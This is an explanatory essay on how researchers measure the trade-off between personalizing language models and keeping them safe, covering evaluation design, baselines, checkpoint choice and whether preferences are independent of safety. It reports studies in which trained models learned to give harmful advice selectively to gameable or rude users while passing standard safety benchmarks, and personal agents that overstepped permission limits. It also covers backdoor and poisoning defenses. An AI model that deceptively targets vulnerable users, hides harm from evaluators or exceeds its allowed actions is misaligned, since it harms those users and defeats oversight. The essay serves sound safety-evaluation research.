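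In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in gameable users and give the others appropriate advice, even when only 2 percent of users were gameable. If a model harmed this 2 percent in three-quarters of their conversations and no one else, its average rate of harm would be only 1.5 percent. The researchers write in a post about the study that the harm to gameable users hardly depended on their share of the population. They suspect that the absolute number of examples matters more, in which case a model with more users could learn to target an even smaller minority.

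The model learned to target gameable users even without the word "gullible" to identify them. In one follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only difference in users' backgrounds was a favorite color, red or blue. The model learned to target those who liked red. In another, both groups started with identical information, so the model had to identify gameable users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

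Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the targeting. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data, up to 75 percent of the training total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. A provider could therefore see better safety results while the same users remained at risk.

The study included no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. Nobody knows what share of real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. The behavior emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters when all users were gameable, so it isn't limited to one small model.

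A newer and larger model can also behave badly toward only some users. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6 on data that included 2,000 stories about sabotage. The model gave harmful advice to rude users 59.9 percent of the time, but to polite users only 2.8 to 9.6 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. A control model trained without such stories gave harmful advice to rude users 5.0 percent of the time. The researchers chose the stories to produce this effect, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would produce it. But a safety test with only polite requests would have missed most of the problem.

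Tests therefore need to include each user's own profile or memories. They can also tailor the requests to the user. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, a language model words harmful requests to suit each user's history and persona. In the discussion below their post, the researchers who ran the therapy experiment expect that a provider could afford to run safety tests regularly on every user's memory, and they think this would catch some of the harmful behavior but probably not all of it.

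### Gain and loss for the same person

The user who gains least from personalization and the user who loses the most safety may be different people. Separate summaries of gain and loss can't show whether they are. Suppose two methods have these effects on 1,000 users, in percentage points:

| Users | Method 1: gain in fit / loss of safety | Method 2: gain in fit / loss of safety |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 12 / 0 | 12 / 20 |
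| Other 500 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 |

Both methods have an average gain of 6 points and an average loss of 10, with the same smallest gain (0), largest loss (20) and standard deviations. But the provider should respond differently to them. With method 1, it can switch personalization off for the second half of the users, which removes all of the safety loss without reducing anyone's gain. With method 2, switching it off for the users who have a safety loss would also remove every gain.

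A study should report each user's gain in fit and loss of safety, perhaps as a scatter plot with one point per person. Someone who wants a villain as an assistant might gain a lot of fit and lose a lot of safety, while someone whose taste the method can't learn might only lose safety. The study should also count the users who lose safety without gaining fit.

Even a large gain in fit may not benefit a user who loses safety. In the therapy experiment, the gameable users were the ones the chatbot harmed, and they rewarded it for doing so. If the fit score were based on their feedback, they would appear to be among the users who gained most.

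Individual points on such a plot will be noisy. If a user's true refusal rate is 94 percent both before and after personalization, and each test uses 50 different requests, the measured loss has a standard error of almost 5 points. Using the same requests both times usually reduces the error, and retesting and pooling also help.

Dong and colleagues had most of the data needed for such a plot, but they reported the safety results of their one-user models only as averages. It is therefore unknown whether the model for user 8, who had the most to gain, also lost the most safety.

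## Baselines, percentages and checkpoint choice

Some reporting choices other than how to average over users can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data. One is whether to report a loss of safety in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate.

### Points and percentages

According to the abstract of *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, memory raised attack success rates by 15.8 to 243.7 percent. The table shows both ends of that range and four cases in between. The last column instead counts safe answers, those the classifier did not label harmful.

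| Model and memory system | ASR without memory | ASR with memory | Rise in points | Rise in percent | Fall in safe answers, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 | 23.13 | 26.79 | 3.66 | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, A-Mem | 23.13 | 29.66 | 6.53 | 28.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, LDAgent | 8.63 | 15.28 | 6.65 | 77.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, A-Mem | 8.63 | 22.23 | 13.60 | 157.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o, MemU | 14.50 | 29.33 | 14.83 | 102.3 | 17.3 |
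| DeepSeek-V3.2, LDAgent | 9.00 | 30.93 | 21.93 | 243.7 | 24.1 |

The largest rise is 6 times the smallest in points but 15 times the smallest in percent, because DeepSeek-V3.2 started from a much lower rate. The same rise in points is larger in percent when the starting model is safer. In the second and third rows, memory added nearly the same number of harmful answers, but the increases were 28% and 77%. Using percentages can also change the ranking, as GPT-4o with MemU had a larger rise than Qwen3-8B with A-Mem in points but a smaller one in percent.

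Percentage points measure harm better than percentages because they give the number of extra harmful answers per 100 requests. Percentages may be more useful for estimating harm in ordinary use, where requests are easier than in the test. If memory multiplies the rate of harmful answers by the same factor in both settings, the percentage increase carries over and the point increase doesn't. PS-Bench doesn't test that assumption.

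Percentage increases also magnify errors in the baseline. In PS-Bench, the rates without memory are all whole percentages in the categories with 100 requests and even percentages in the privacy category, which has 50. This suggests that the baseline uses one answer per request. If ten more answers outside the privacy category had been harmful, the baseline would be 1.25 points higher. The reported increases would then range from 9.9 to 202 percent instead of 15.8 to 244 percent, while the increases in percentage points would shrink only from 3.7 to 2.4 and from 21.9 to 20.7.

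### Which model to compare with

The safeguard tested on PS-Bench, a reminder added to the prompt, lowered GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate with A-Mem to 24.14 percent. This rate is 18.6 percent lower than that of the same assistant without the reminder, but 1 percentage point higher than that of the assistant without memory. The first comparison shows whether the safeguard helps, which matters to someone who has already decided to offer memory. Someone still deciding whether to offer it needs the second.

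By these figures, the reminder removed 85 percent of the rise that memory caused. However, a table in the paper's appendix gives 19.00 percent without memory and 25.00 percent with the reminder, for what appear to be the same two tests. By those figures, the reminder removed only 44 percent of the rise and left the assistant 6 points above the baseline. If the appendix is right, the A-Mem results give much weaker support to the paper's conclusion that the reminder largely restores safety to the level without memory.

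A fourth test, of the assistant without memory but with the reminder, would help in either case. The reminder's general instruction to refuse dangerous requests might make that assistant safer too. Suppose its attack success rate fell from 23 to 18 percent. With the reminder, the assistant with A-Mem would then be 6 points worse than the one without memory, about the same gap as without it. The reminder would have made both assistants more cautious without reducing the effect of memory.

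Research on backdoors in image classifiers has developed this kind of control further. An attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data so that a small pattern in an image triggers a wrong answer. Defenses that remove the backdoor usually lower accuracy on ordinary images, and benchmarks treat that drop as the price of removal. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, checked this with a twin, a model trained in the same way with no poison or too little to create a working backdoor. They ran the same defense on both models and measured accuracy Q on ordinary images:

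- reported cost = Q(poisoned model) − Q(poisoned model after the defense)
- tare = Q(twin) − Q(twin after the defense)

The name "tare" refers to the weight of an empty container, which a shop subtracts from the weight on the scale. In the main comparison, seven of eight defenses lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, even though it had no backdoor to remove. For two of them, this drop, the tare, was larger than the total reported accuracy loss.

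A badly trained starting model can even make a defense appear to improve accuracy. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, the settings file schedules the first reduction in learning rate for the moment training ends, so it never happens. Defenses based on fine-tuning then complete the training and raise accuracy. On the twin for one of these attacks, such defenses raised accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When Xu and colleagues corrected only the schedule, the same defenses lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. Of the 48 defense papers they read in full, two relied on results of this kind to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy.

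These numbers come from image classifiers and don't transfer to language models, but the design does. Suppose a defense continues training Mara's adapted model on safety examples, and its fit falls from 70 to 67. The researchers could train a copy of the adapted model for the same number of steps on harmless examples unrelated to safety or to Mara. If the copy's fit falls to 68, two of the three lost points come from further training of any kind, and a shorter training run might avoid them. Xu and colleagues don't subtract the twin's loss of accuracy from the poisoned model's to isolate the loss caused by removal, because their two models start at different levels of accuracy. The subtraction works for Mara's two copies because they start from the same model.

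### Which checkpoint to report

Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and a paper usually reports one of them. The choice can matter a lot, as the SafeLoRA results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues show. On GSM8k, plain LoRA raised Llama-8B's accuracy from 45.9 to 68.5 percent, and 6.9 percent of the trained model's responses were harmful. SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint had 49.7 percent accuracy and 2.5 percent harmful responses, while its most accurate checkpoint had 67.8 percent accuracy and 3.2 percent harmful responses.

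SafeLoRA's safest and most accurate checkpoints are both safer than plain LoRA, but the safest lowers accuracy by 18.7 points and the most accurate by 0.7. Readers would conclude that the defense removes five-sixths of the benefit of fine-tuning if the paper reported the safest checkpoint, and almost none of it if the paper reported the most accurate one. The second conclusion is more reasonable here, because choosing the safest checkpoint over the most accurate one would avoid about a dozen harmful responses to 1,840 prompts, but the model would get about 240 more of the 1,319 test problems wrong.

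Some of the safest checkpoint's advantage may also be luck, because the same prompts were used to select it from 20 checkpoints and to score it. If all 20 had a true harm rate of 3 percent and their errors were independent, the lowest measured rate would be about 2.3 percent. The effect is probably smaller, because every checkpoint answers the same prompts, so the errors aren't fully independent.

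The selection rule also has to be the same for every method. The LoRA checkpoint here is the most accurate one, so comparing it with SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint mixes the effect of the defense with the effect of selecting for safety. A fair comparison uses each method's most accurate checkpoint. A provider with a fixed safety limit could instead compare each method's most accurate checkpoint within that limit.

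### Repeated runs and temperature

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models that differ in safety, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for five training runs of each model that differed only in the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness scores of a Llama-1B model trained for four passes on the harmless Dolly dataset ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

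Every fine-tuned model was still substantially more harmful than its starting model. A single run can therefore be enough to show a large loss of safety, but not to rank two defenses a few points apart. SaRFT's lead of almost 9 points over the next-best defense in the role-play experiments is about as large as the spread between those Llama-1B copies, although averaging over ten characters removes some of the random variation.

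Answers also vary between runs of the same model. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1. Yet average compliance across four models was lowest (3.0 percent) at temperature 1, perhaps because more random answers are less coherent and so less useful for a harmful request.

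A higher temperature can make a model look slightly safer on average while making each answer harder to predict. Evaluators should test the base, adapted and defended models at the same temperature, preferably the one the product uses. Sampling several answers per request is especially important when measuring the loss of safety for a single user.

### Many comparisons and unequal effort

A study that tests many models will find some differences by chance. With eight independent tests and no real effects, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one p-value will be below 0.05. Yildirim tested whether adding the mental health disclosure to the biography changed how much of the harmless tasks an agent completed. Three of the eight models had p-values below 0.05: Claude Opus 4.5 (0.017), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.018) and DeepSeek 3.2 (0.030).

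Yildirim then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those a study reports. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. If a later value in the list comes out lower, it replaces the earlier one. Sonnet's p-value, the second smallest, becomes 0.018 × 8/2 = 0.072. After the correction, none of the three p-values is below 0.05.

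A paper could therefore report an effect in three models or in none. Either report would omit that completion fell in all eight models, by 3.1 points on average. If completion were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would fall in all eight only once in 256 times. The models did the same tasks, so their results aren't independent, but the disclosure probably has a small effect that the study was too small to establish for any one model.

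Unequal effort can also decide which method wins. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the original tests of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA adapted different layers and used different training settings, harmful questions and judges, so their published scores can't show which defense is better. Within a single study, researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. If chance alone moves scores by about 1 point, the best of 20 equally good settings will score about 1.9 points above their average, while the best of three will score only about 0.8 above it, so each method should get the same number of tries.

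The amount of clean data available to a defense also matters. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, one defense lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1 percent of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it.

### What OpenAI discloses about personalization

Developers could run their own safety tests with personalization on and off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a commitment that personalization in products like ChatGPT should never override any principle above the level of a "guideline". Only tests can show whether the models meet this commitment.

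OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports many such results, but the main ones provide little information about personalization. OpenAI based its principal tests of harmful requests on difficult conversations from real use and ran them on the model without the product's other safeguards. The descriptions of these tests and of the jailbreak tests don't mention saved memories or custom instructions (requests that a user writes once to apply to all conversations), so readers can't tell whether either was present or how much turning them on would change the scores.

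The card does cover some kinds of user context. OpenAI tested the model with its protections for users under 18 in place, but the published comparison is with an older model, not with the same model treating the user as an adult. It also repeated some tests on self-harm and violence with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates with the similar aim of recognizing risk that emerges over time. These features use what the system knows about a user to make it more careful. In PS-Bench, ordinary memories made models less careful, so good results with safety context don't show that ordinary memories are safe.

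An appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, comes closer to a test of accumulated context. Each agent did an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final task in the same environment, while the limits on what it was allowed to do often changed. OpenAI found no severe breaches, but the share of runs with moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6 to 19.7 percent when the intervening tasks increased from five to ten. The test measures whether an agent oversteps its instructions, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

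For the same appendix, OpenAI ran several tests on one model in two products, dots and the coding agent Codex, and compared the results. It could use the same design to compare ChatGPT with and without a user's memories.

### What a study needs to report

The table lists the minimum that readers need in order to check a reported trade-off.

| What to report | What readers can then check |
|---|---|
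| Fit and safety scores for the base, adapted and defended models, with the number of test items | The change in points or percent, against any of the three baselines |
| A control with the same amount of further training but no safety content, if the defense adds training | How much of the defense's cost comes from training of any kind |
| The rule for choosing checkpoints, and the number of settings tried for each method | Whether every method had the same chance to do well |
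| The number of training runs and of answers per request, the temperature, and the spread of results | Whether a difference is larger than chance would produce |
| Every comparison made, with the correction for multiple tests | Whether the paper highlights only the lucky results |
| The personal data, memories and instructions present in each test, and any harmful examples in the training data | Whether the result applies to ordinary users or to attackers |
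| The test requests, the judge, and a check that the answers are coherent | Whether a change in score reflects a change in safety |
| Each user's gain in fit and loss of safety | Whether the average hides users who only lose |

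## Are most personal preferences independent of safety?

Many plans for personalized assistants assume that most of what people want, such as shorter answers or a friendlier tone, is unrelated to safety. If that is right, a model could adapt to each user's tastes and keep all of its safety behavior. Researchers often call preferences and safety "orthogonal", a term that can mean any of three things.

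| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Independence across people | A person's taste in style doesn't predict how much harm that person would accept in an answer | Have the same people choose between answers that differ in style and between answers that differ in harm, then correlate the two sets of choices |
| Independence of behavior | Changing a model's style leaves its safety behavior unchanged | Adapt a model to a style and rerun the safety tests, with a control model trained on other harmless data |
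| Separate directions | Style and safety depend on different directions in the model's weights or activations | Remove the directions linked to safety from an update, then check that harmful answers fall and the style stays |

One of these claims can hold while another fails. The simulated users in P-SOUPS differ only in the expertise, informativeness and style they prefer, and have no views about harm. Fitting a reward model to one of these users still lowered the model's safety score by 10 points. A provider mainly needs independence of behavior, and the other two claims matter as reasons to expect it.

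### Personalization within fixed limits

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) bases a policy on independence between personal preferences and safety. The position paper argues that models should learn individual preferences because a model trained on averaged ones can get formality, detail and tone wrong for the same person.

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization" in response to the objection that a different model for each user would leave no shared standard to audit. It sorts behavior into three groups, based on whether the behavior mainly affects the user or other people. Providers may freely adapt style, tone, verbosity, format, level of expertise and language register. They may adapt answers on value-laden topics or for vulnerable people only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy,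 safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms others must stay the same for everyone.

That principle doesn't fully account for the list. Advice on self-harm mainly affects the user, but under the paper's proposal, content that could harm users stays universal too. The bigger, practical problem is that the policy works only if a provider can change a model's tone without changing its accuracy or its refusals, and the paper doesn't test this assumption.

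The paper also warns, in its discussion of privacy, that systems can predict people's political views and health conditions from their preferences about communication style. If so, those preferences may well reveal something about people's attitudes to harm, in which case the two would not be independent across people.

No published study appears to have measured this correlation. Noisy measurements would make it look smaller than it is. If each set of choices has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2, and a study would need about 200 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

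The answer matters most for methods that build each user's reward model from a weighted combination of shared reward functions. If people who like blunt answers also tend to accept insults, one of the shared functions might reward both. A user who chose blunt answers would then get a higher weight on that function, and her reward model would start to give higher scores to insulting answers, even though she never chose any.

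### Changes that stayed narrow

Some experiments have changed one behavior with little effect on others. In PS-Bench, memories about a theme such as money trouble made harmful answers more common mainly in related categories.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found a similar pattern for personal values. They used questionnaires that measure how much someone cares about each of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition or concern for others. For each request for advice, their system picks the two relevant values that matter most to the user and names them in the prompt. In a test with 51 people, readers rated how strongly the answers expressed various values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings rose by 0.19 for the two chosen values, 0.01 for other relevant values and 0.00 for irrelevant ones.

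The change was narrow but small, so a side effect a tenth as large, 0.02 points, would be too small for this study to detect. A stronger version of the method also trains adapters, and it matched users' value profiles better. But people rated the logic of its answers at 3.88 out of 5, compared with 4.10 for the unpersonalized model. The reader test of the 19 values didn't include the stronger version, and the study didn't test either version with harmful requests.

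The method worked worst for users who care most about power, status and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults. If they are right, the training that makes models safe also makes it harder to fit them to some ordinary values.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) did test harmful requests. The study trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on human preference data with the labels reversed, so that some learned to prefer the more harmful of two answers and others the less helpful one. The attack success rate averaged 26.6 percent for the first group and 15.3 percent for the second, compared with 11.2 percent for adapters trained on the good answers.

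Training on reversed helpfulness preferences raised harmful compliance by about 4 points, compared with 15 for reversed harmlessness, and longer training didn't reliably increase the effect. This supports the view that helpfulness and safety behavior are independent, but a model that learns to be unhelpful may also give less help with harmful requests, which could hide some damage to its refusals. Few users want a less helpful assistant, so a test with a preference that people actually have is more informative.

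### Lists, poems and legal documents

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) ran such a test. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and separated the topic of each from its style. Mistral-Nemo refused the bare phrase "chemical warfare agents" but complied when asked to create a list of them. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the request included its style phrase. Part of this difference might arise because a bare topic is hardly a request, but the effect also appeared in a separate experiment with artificial style phrases.

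They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, rewritten as requests for lists or poems, or with no style. The attack success rate rose in every case, most when the harmful test requests used the same style as the training data and least after training on varied styles. Adding more training examples without a style reduced the effect. The model seems to have learned to comply with any request that resembles its training data.

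A user who likes lists will probably also ask for one when requesting something harmful, so a test with plainly worded requests could miss much of the loss in safety behavior.

The researchers also tried a defense called SafeStyle, which adds 50 examples of safe responses to harmful requests, rewritten in the style of the training data. The table gives results for the same Llama model after training on 10,000 examples of each style. All figures are changes in percentage points from the original model. The win rates are against GPT-4o on ordinary requests in that style, corrected for length.

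| Style | ASR, no safety examples | ASR, safety examples in mixed styles | ASR, SafeStyle | Win rate, no safety examples | Win rate, SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | +8.6 | +7.0 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +16.8 | +16.6 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | +7.5 | +7.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | +19.7 | +16.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
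| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Without safety examples, the attack success rate rose by 35 points on average, so safety behavior was far from independent of style. With SafeStyle, the attack success rate fell below its original level for every style, and the model kept about 95 percent of the average gain in win rate. Even safety examples in mixed styles removed most of the rise.

A preference for legal documents therefore doesn't conflict with refusing dangerous requests. Ordinary training accidentally links the two, and a few dozen examples can break the link. SafeStyle may make a model refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous, since its attack success rates are lower than the original model's. The win rates show only that the model still answers ordinary requests.

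### Warmth and accuracy

The warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but their training data included a defense. The researchers sampled conversations equally from six categories, one of which was refusals, so that the models wouldn't unlearn them. About 270 of the 1,617 conversations would have come from that category, and the researchers rewrote those responses in the warm style too. That is more than five times as many safety examples as SafeStyle uses, in a much smaller dataset. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether warm training would leave refusals intact without those examples.

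The data included nothing to preserve accuracy, and the warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The average gap in error rates between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

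Four checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the errors:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A general loss of ability therefore can't explain the result for the other four.
- Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877. After a correction for length, the increase in errors was still 7.0 points.
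- The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.
- Asking three of the original models to be warm, with no training at all, also lowered accuracy, though by less and less consistently.

In Gârbacea's scheme, providers may freely adapt tone but must keep accuracy the same for everyone. Here, a warmer tone lowered accuracy, though the cold models had no such drop. A user who wants sympathy therefore gets more wrong answers about medicine, while one who wants curt answers may lose no accuracy.

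Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that models learn this habit from human text. They propose training on examples that are both warm and honest, such as a skilled therapist disagreeing with a client. This would help preserve accuracy as SafeStyle helps preserve refusals, but they haven't tested it.

### Separate directions in weights and activations

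Several defenses, including SaLoRA, assume that safety has its own directions inside the model. *LSSF* (2026) expresses the assumption as an equation for the change in weights that fine-tuning causes:

δ = τ_task − τ_safe + τ_other

Here τ_task is the change that the user's task requires, τ_safe is the safety component that training removed, and τ_other is everything else. The method adds the safety component back and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. If τ_safe and τ_task point partly in the same direction, the repair will also change how the model does the task.

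*Safety at One Shot* provides some support for such methods. Correcting a model along 20 directions was enough to restore its safety after harmful fine-tuning, and the paper reports no loss of usefulness.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models and reached the opposite conclusion. They computed how alignment training had changed each model's weights and ranked the directions of that change by size. They then fine-tuned each aligned model on mathematics mixed with 20 percent harmful answers, and kept only the part of the update that lay along the top-ranked directions. If these directions were specific to safety, the retained part would carry most of the harmful behavior and little of the mathematical skill.

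For Qwen2.5-3B, keeping the top half of the directions preserved similar shares of the rise in harmfulness (42 percent) and the gain in mathematics (33 percent). For Qwen2.5-7B, the shares were 45 and 14 percent, which suggests some separation between the two effects. The 14 percent figure is imprecise because training raised that model's accuracy by only 7 points.

They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In the aligned models, harmful updates overlapped most with updates from mathematics. This is evidence against safety having its own directions, which alignment training and harmful training should both change. Similarly, the model's activations on harmful prompts from two datasets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with its activations on mathematics prompts.

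However, an overlap score can miss a small difference that matters. If two sets of prompts each use 100 directions and share 99 of them, the overlap is 0.99, but a direction they don't share could still determine whether the model refuses. The results are therefore compatible with *Safety at One Shot*, since a few directions can be enough to restore refusals even if the model also uses them for other things.

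Paul's adapters appear to separate much more cleanly. A simple classifier perfectly identified from the weights whether an adapter had learned reversed harmlessness or reversed helpfulness, and the adapters' weights differed most between these two groups. The two groups' updates could still have a lot in common, because principal component analysis, the method that found this difference, normally subtracts the average update first, which removes whatever the groups share. The study also found that the directions separating the groups in the weights hardly matched those in the activations, with a cosine of at most about 0.1, so measuring separation in one can't replace measuring it in the other.

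Because these results are so mixed, developers should check for separation in their own models. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, lets them do this. None of these studies used personal preferences, and a preference for short answers may share more or fewer directions with safety than mathematics does.

### Why an orthogonal update can still do damage

Even if a preference and safety do have separate directions at the start of training, safety may still suffer. Let S be the model's safety score and d the change in its weights. For small changes,

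change in S ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The gradient g points in the direction that raises safety fastest. The matrix H contains the second derivatives, which describe how sharply safety curves in each direction. If d is orthogonal to g, the first term is zero.

Orthogonality to g guarantees little for a model with good safety training. Such a model is near a peak of S, where g is close to zero. The first term is then tiny for every possible update, whether or not it is orthogonal to g, and almost all of the loss in S comes from the second term.

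Suppose the curvature of safety in one direction is −8. A step of 0.1 in that direction changes safety by ½ × (−8) × 0.1² = −0.04, and a step of 0.3 changes it by −0.36. The second step is three times as long and reduces safety by nine times as much. To protect safety, an update has to avoid the sharply curved directions or stay very short.

Springer and colleagues point out that training doesn't move weights at random, so chance alone doesn't ensure that harmless updates avoid the sensitive directions. If 20 of an adapter's 10 million directions are sensitive, a random update has on average only two millionths of its squared length in them. But if a training update has a sensitive component from the start, the distance moved in that direction grows in proportion to training time t, and the safety loss grows with t². If the update starts out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and bends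 toward them later, the distance grows with t² and the loss with t⁴. In this second case, using the example with a curvature of −8, a drift of 0.1 after one unit of training would become 0.4 after two, and the loss would rise from 0.04 to 0.64.

They conclude that a defense which computes the safe directions once, before training, protects the model only early in training. SaLoRA partly avoids this problem because its filter acts on the adapter throughout training, which keeps the update out of the filtered directions. But other directions may become sensitive as the weights change. Li and colleagues, who designed SaLoRA, are more pessimistic about the start of training, arguing that harmless prompts activate the weights responsible for safety, so the gradient isn't orthogonal to those weights even at first.

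The argument has two main weaknesses. First, it assumes that the model starts at a peak of safety, and many don't. Qwen-3-4B became safer when Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless tasks, which would be impossible at a peak. For such a model, g isn't zero, so the effect of a small update on safety depends on the update's direction relative to g.

The evidence for the theory is also incomplete. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored how much each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for data that made the models more harmful. With LoRA, the usual choice for per-user adapters, the score had no clear relationship to harm. Measuring the bending itself required too much computation, so the growth with t⁴ remains a prediction.

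### Preferences about safety itself

Some preferences concern safety directly, so they can't be independent of it. Diaconescu and colleagues built profiles of how sensitive each user is to toxic language. A model that swears may better suit someone who doesn't mind profanity, but a universal toxicity test will count the swearing as a loss of safety.

The conflict with safety is clearer when people need restricted information for their work. A model that refuses questions about samples of the Nipah virus protects the public but also denies a vaccine researcher information they may need. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider check a user's credentials and then load an adapter that relaxes refusals in one field only. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused with each adapter. The first three columns of numbers cover expert-level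 questions about security risks, and the last covers generally harmful requests, such as those involving violence or hate.

| Field allowed | Chemical | Biological | Cyber | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| Chemical | 7.2 | 75.2 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Biological | 87.7 | 10.1 | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| Cyber | 93.5 | 85.4 | 2.9 | 85.2 |

For an authorized chemist, the drop in refusals from 96.4 to 7.2 percent is the adapter's intended effect. A universal refusal test would count the same 89 points as lost safety. Plotting the personalization gain against this safety loss would show a perfect trade-off because both axes measure the same refusals, so the plot would provide no information about the method.

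The useful measure is how much refusals fall outside the authorized field. The chemical adapter lowered refusals of biological questions by 18 points, and the cyber adapter lowered refusals of generally harmful requests by 14. Spillover depends on the method. When CAST, a competing approach that steers the model's activations, allowed chemical questions, refusals fell by 47 points for biological questions and 48 for cyber ones.

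Gârbacea's scheme would treat content that could harm others the same way for everyone, whatever preferences a user states. PALETTE relies on a credential the provider has checked. This is better evidence than a stated preference, but PALETTE still breaks a strictly universal rule.

### How many preferences the evidence covers

Nobody has measured what share of people's preferences are unrelated to safety. As a rough substitute, we can look at the six things Gârbacea would let providers adapt freely. Training experiments have found side effects for nearly all of them. Xiao and colleagues' lists and code cover format, and their legal and Shakespearean texts are close to register. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models cover tone. P-SOUPS covers expertise, style and something close to verbosity.

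The case that personal preferences affect safety behavior therefore covers most everyday preferences, but only when a provider trains on them and adds nothing to protect safety. It is strongest for format, because the P-SOUPS result concerns reward models and simulated users, and the warmth result concerns accuracy rather than refusals.

The evidence for independence covers fewer preferences. The studies of memory themes and value profiles changed only the prompt, and the value study did not test safety. SafeStyle, which covers six writing styles, best supports the weaker claim that a provider can satisfy a preference and keep the model safe. This claim probably holds for most style preferences, but the stronger claim, that training on them does not affect safety, probably fails for many.

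Preferences about safety are probably a small share of the total, since few people need answers about dangerous viruses. Preferences about values are a larger group that falls between safety and style, and Gârbacea would adapt models to them only with safeguards. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. No experiment has tested whether fitting a model to a person's values changes what it refuses.
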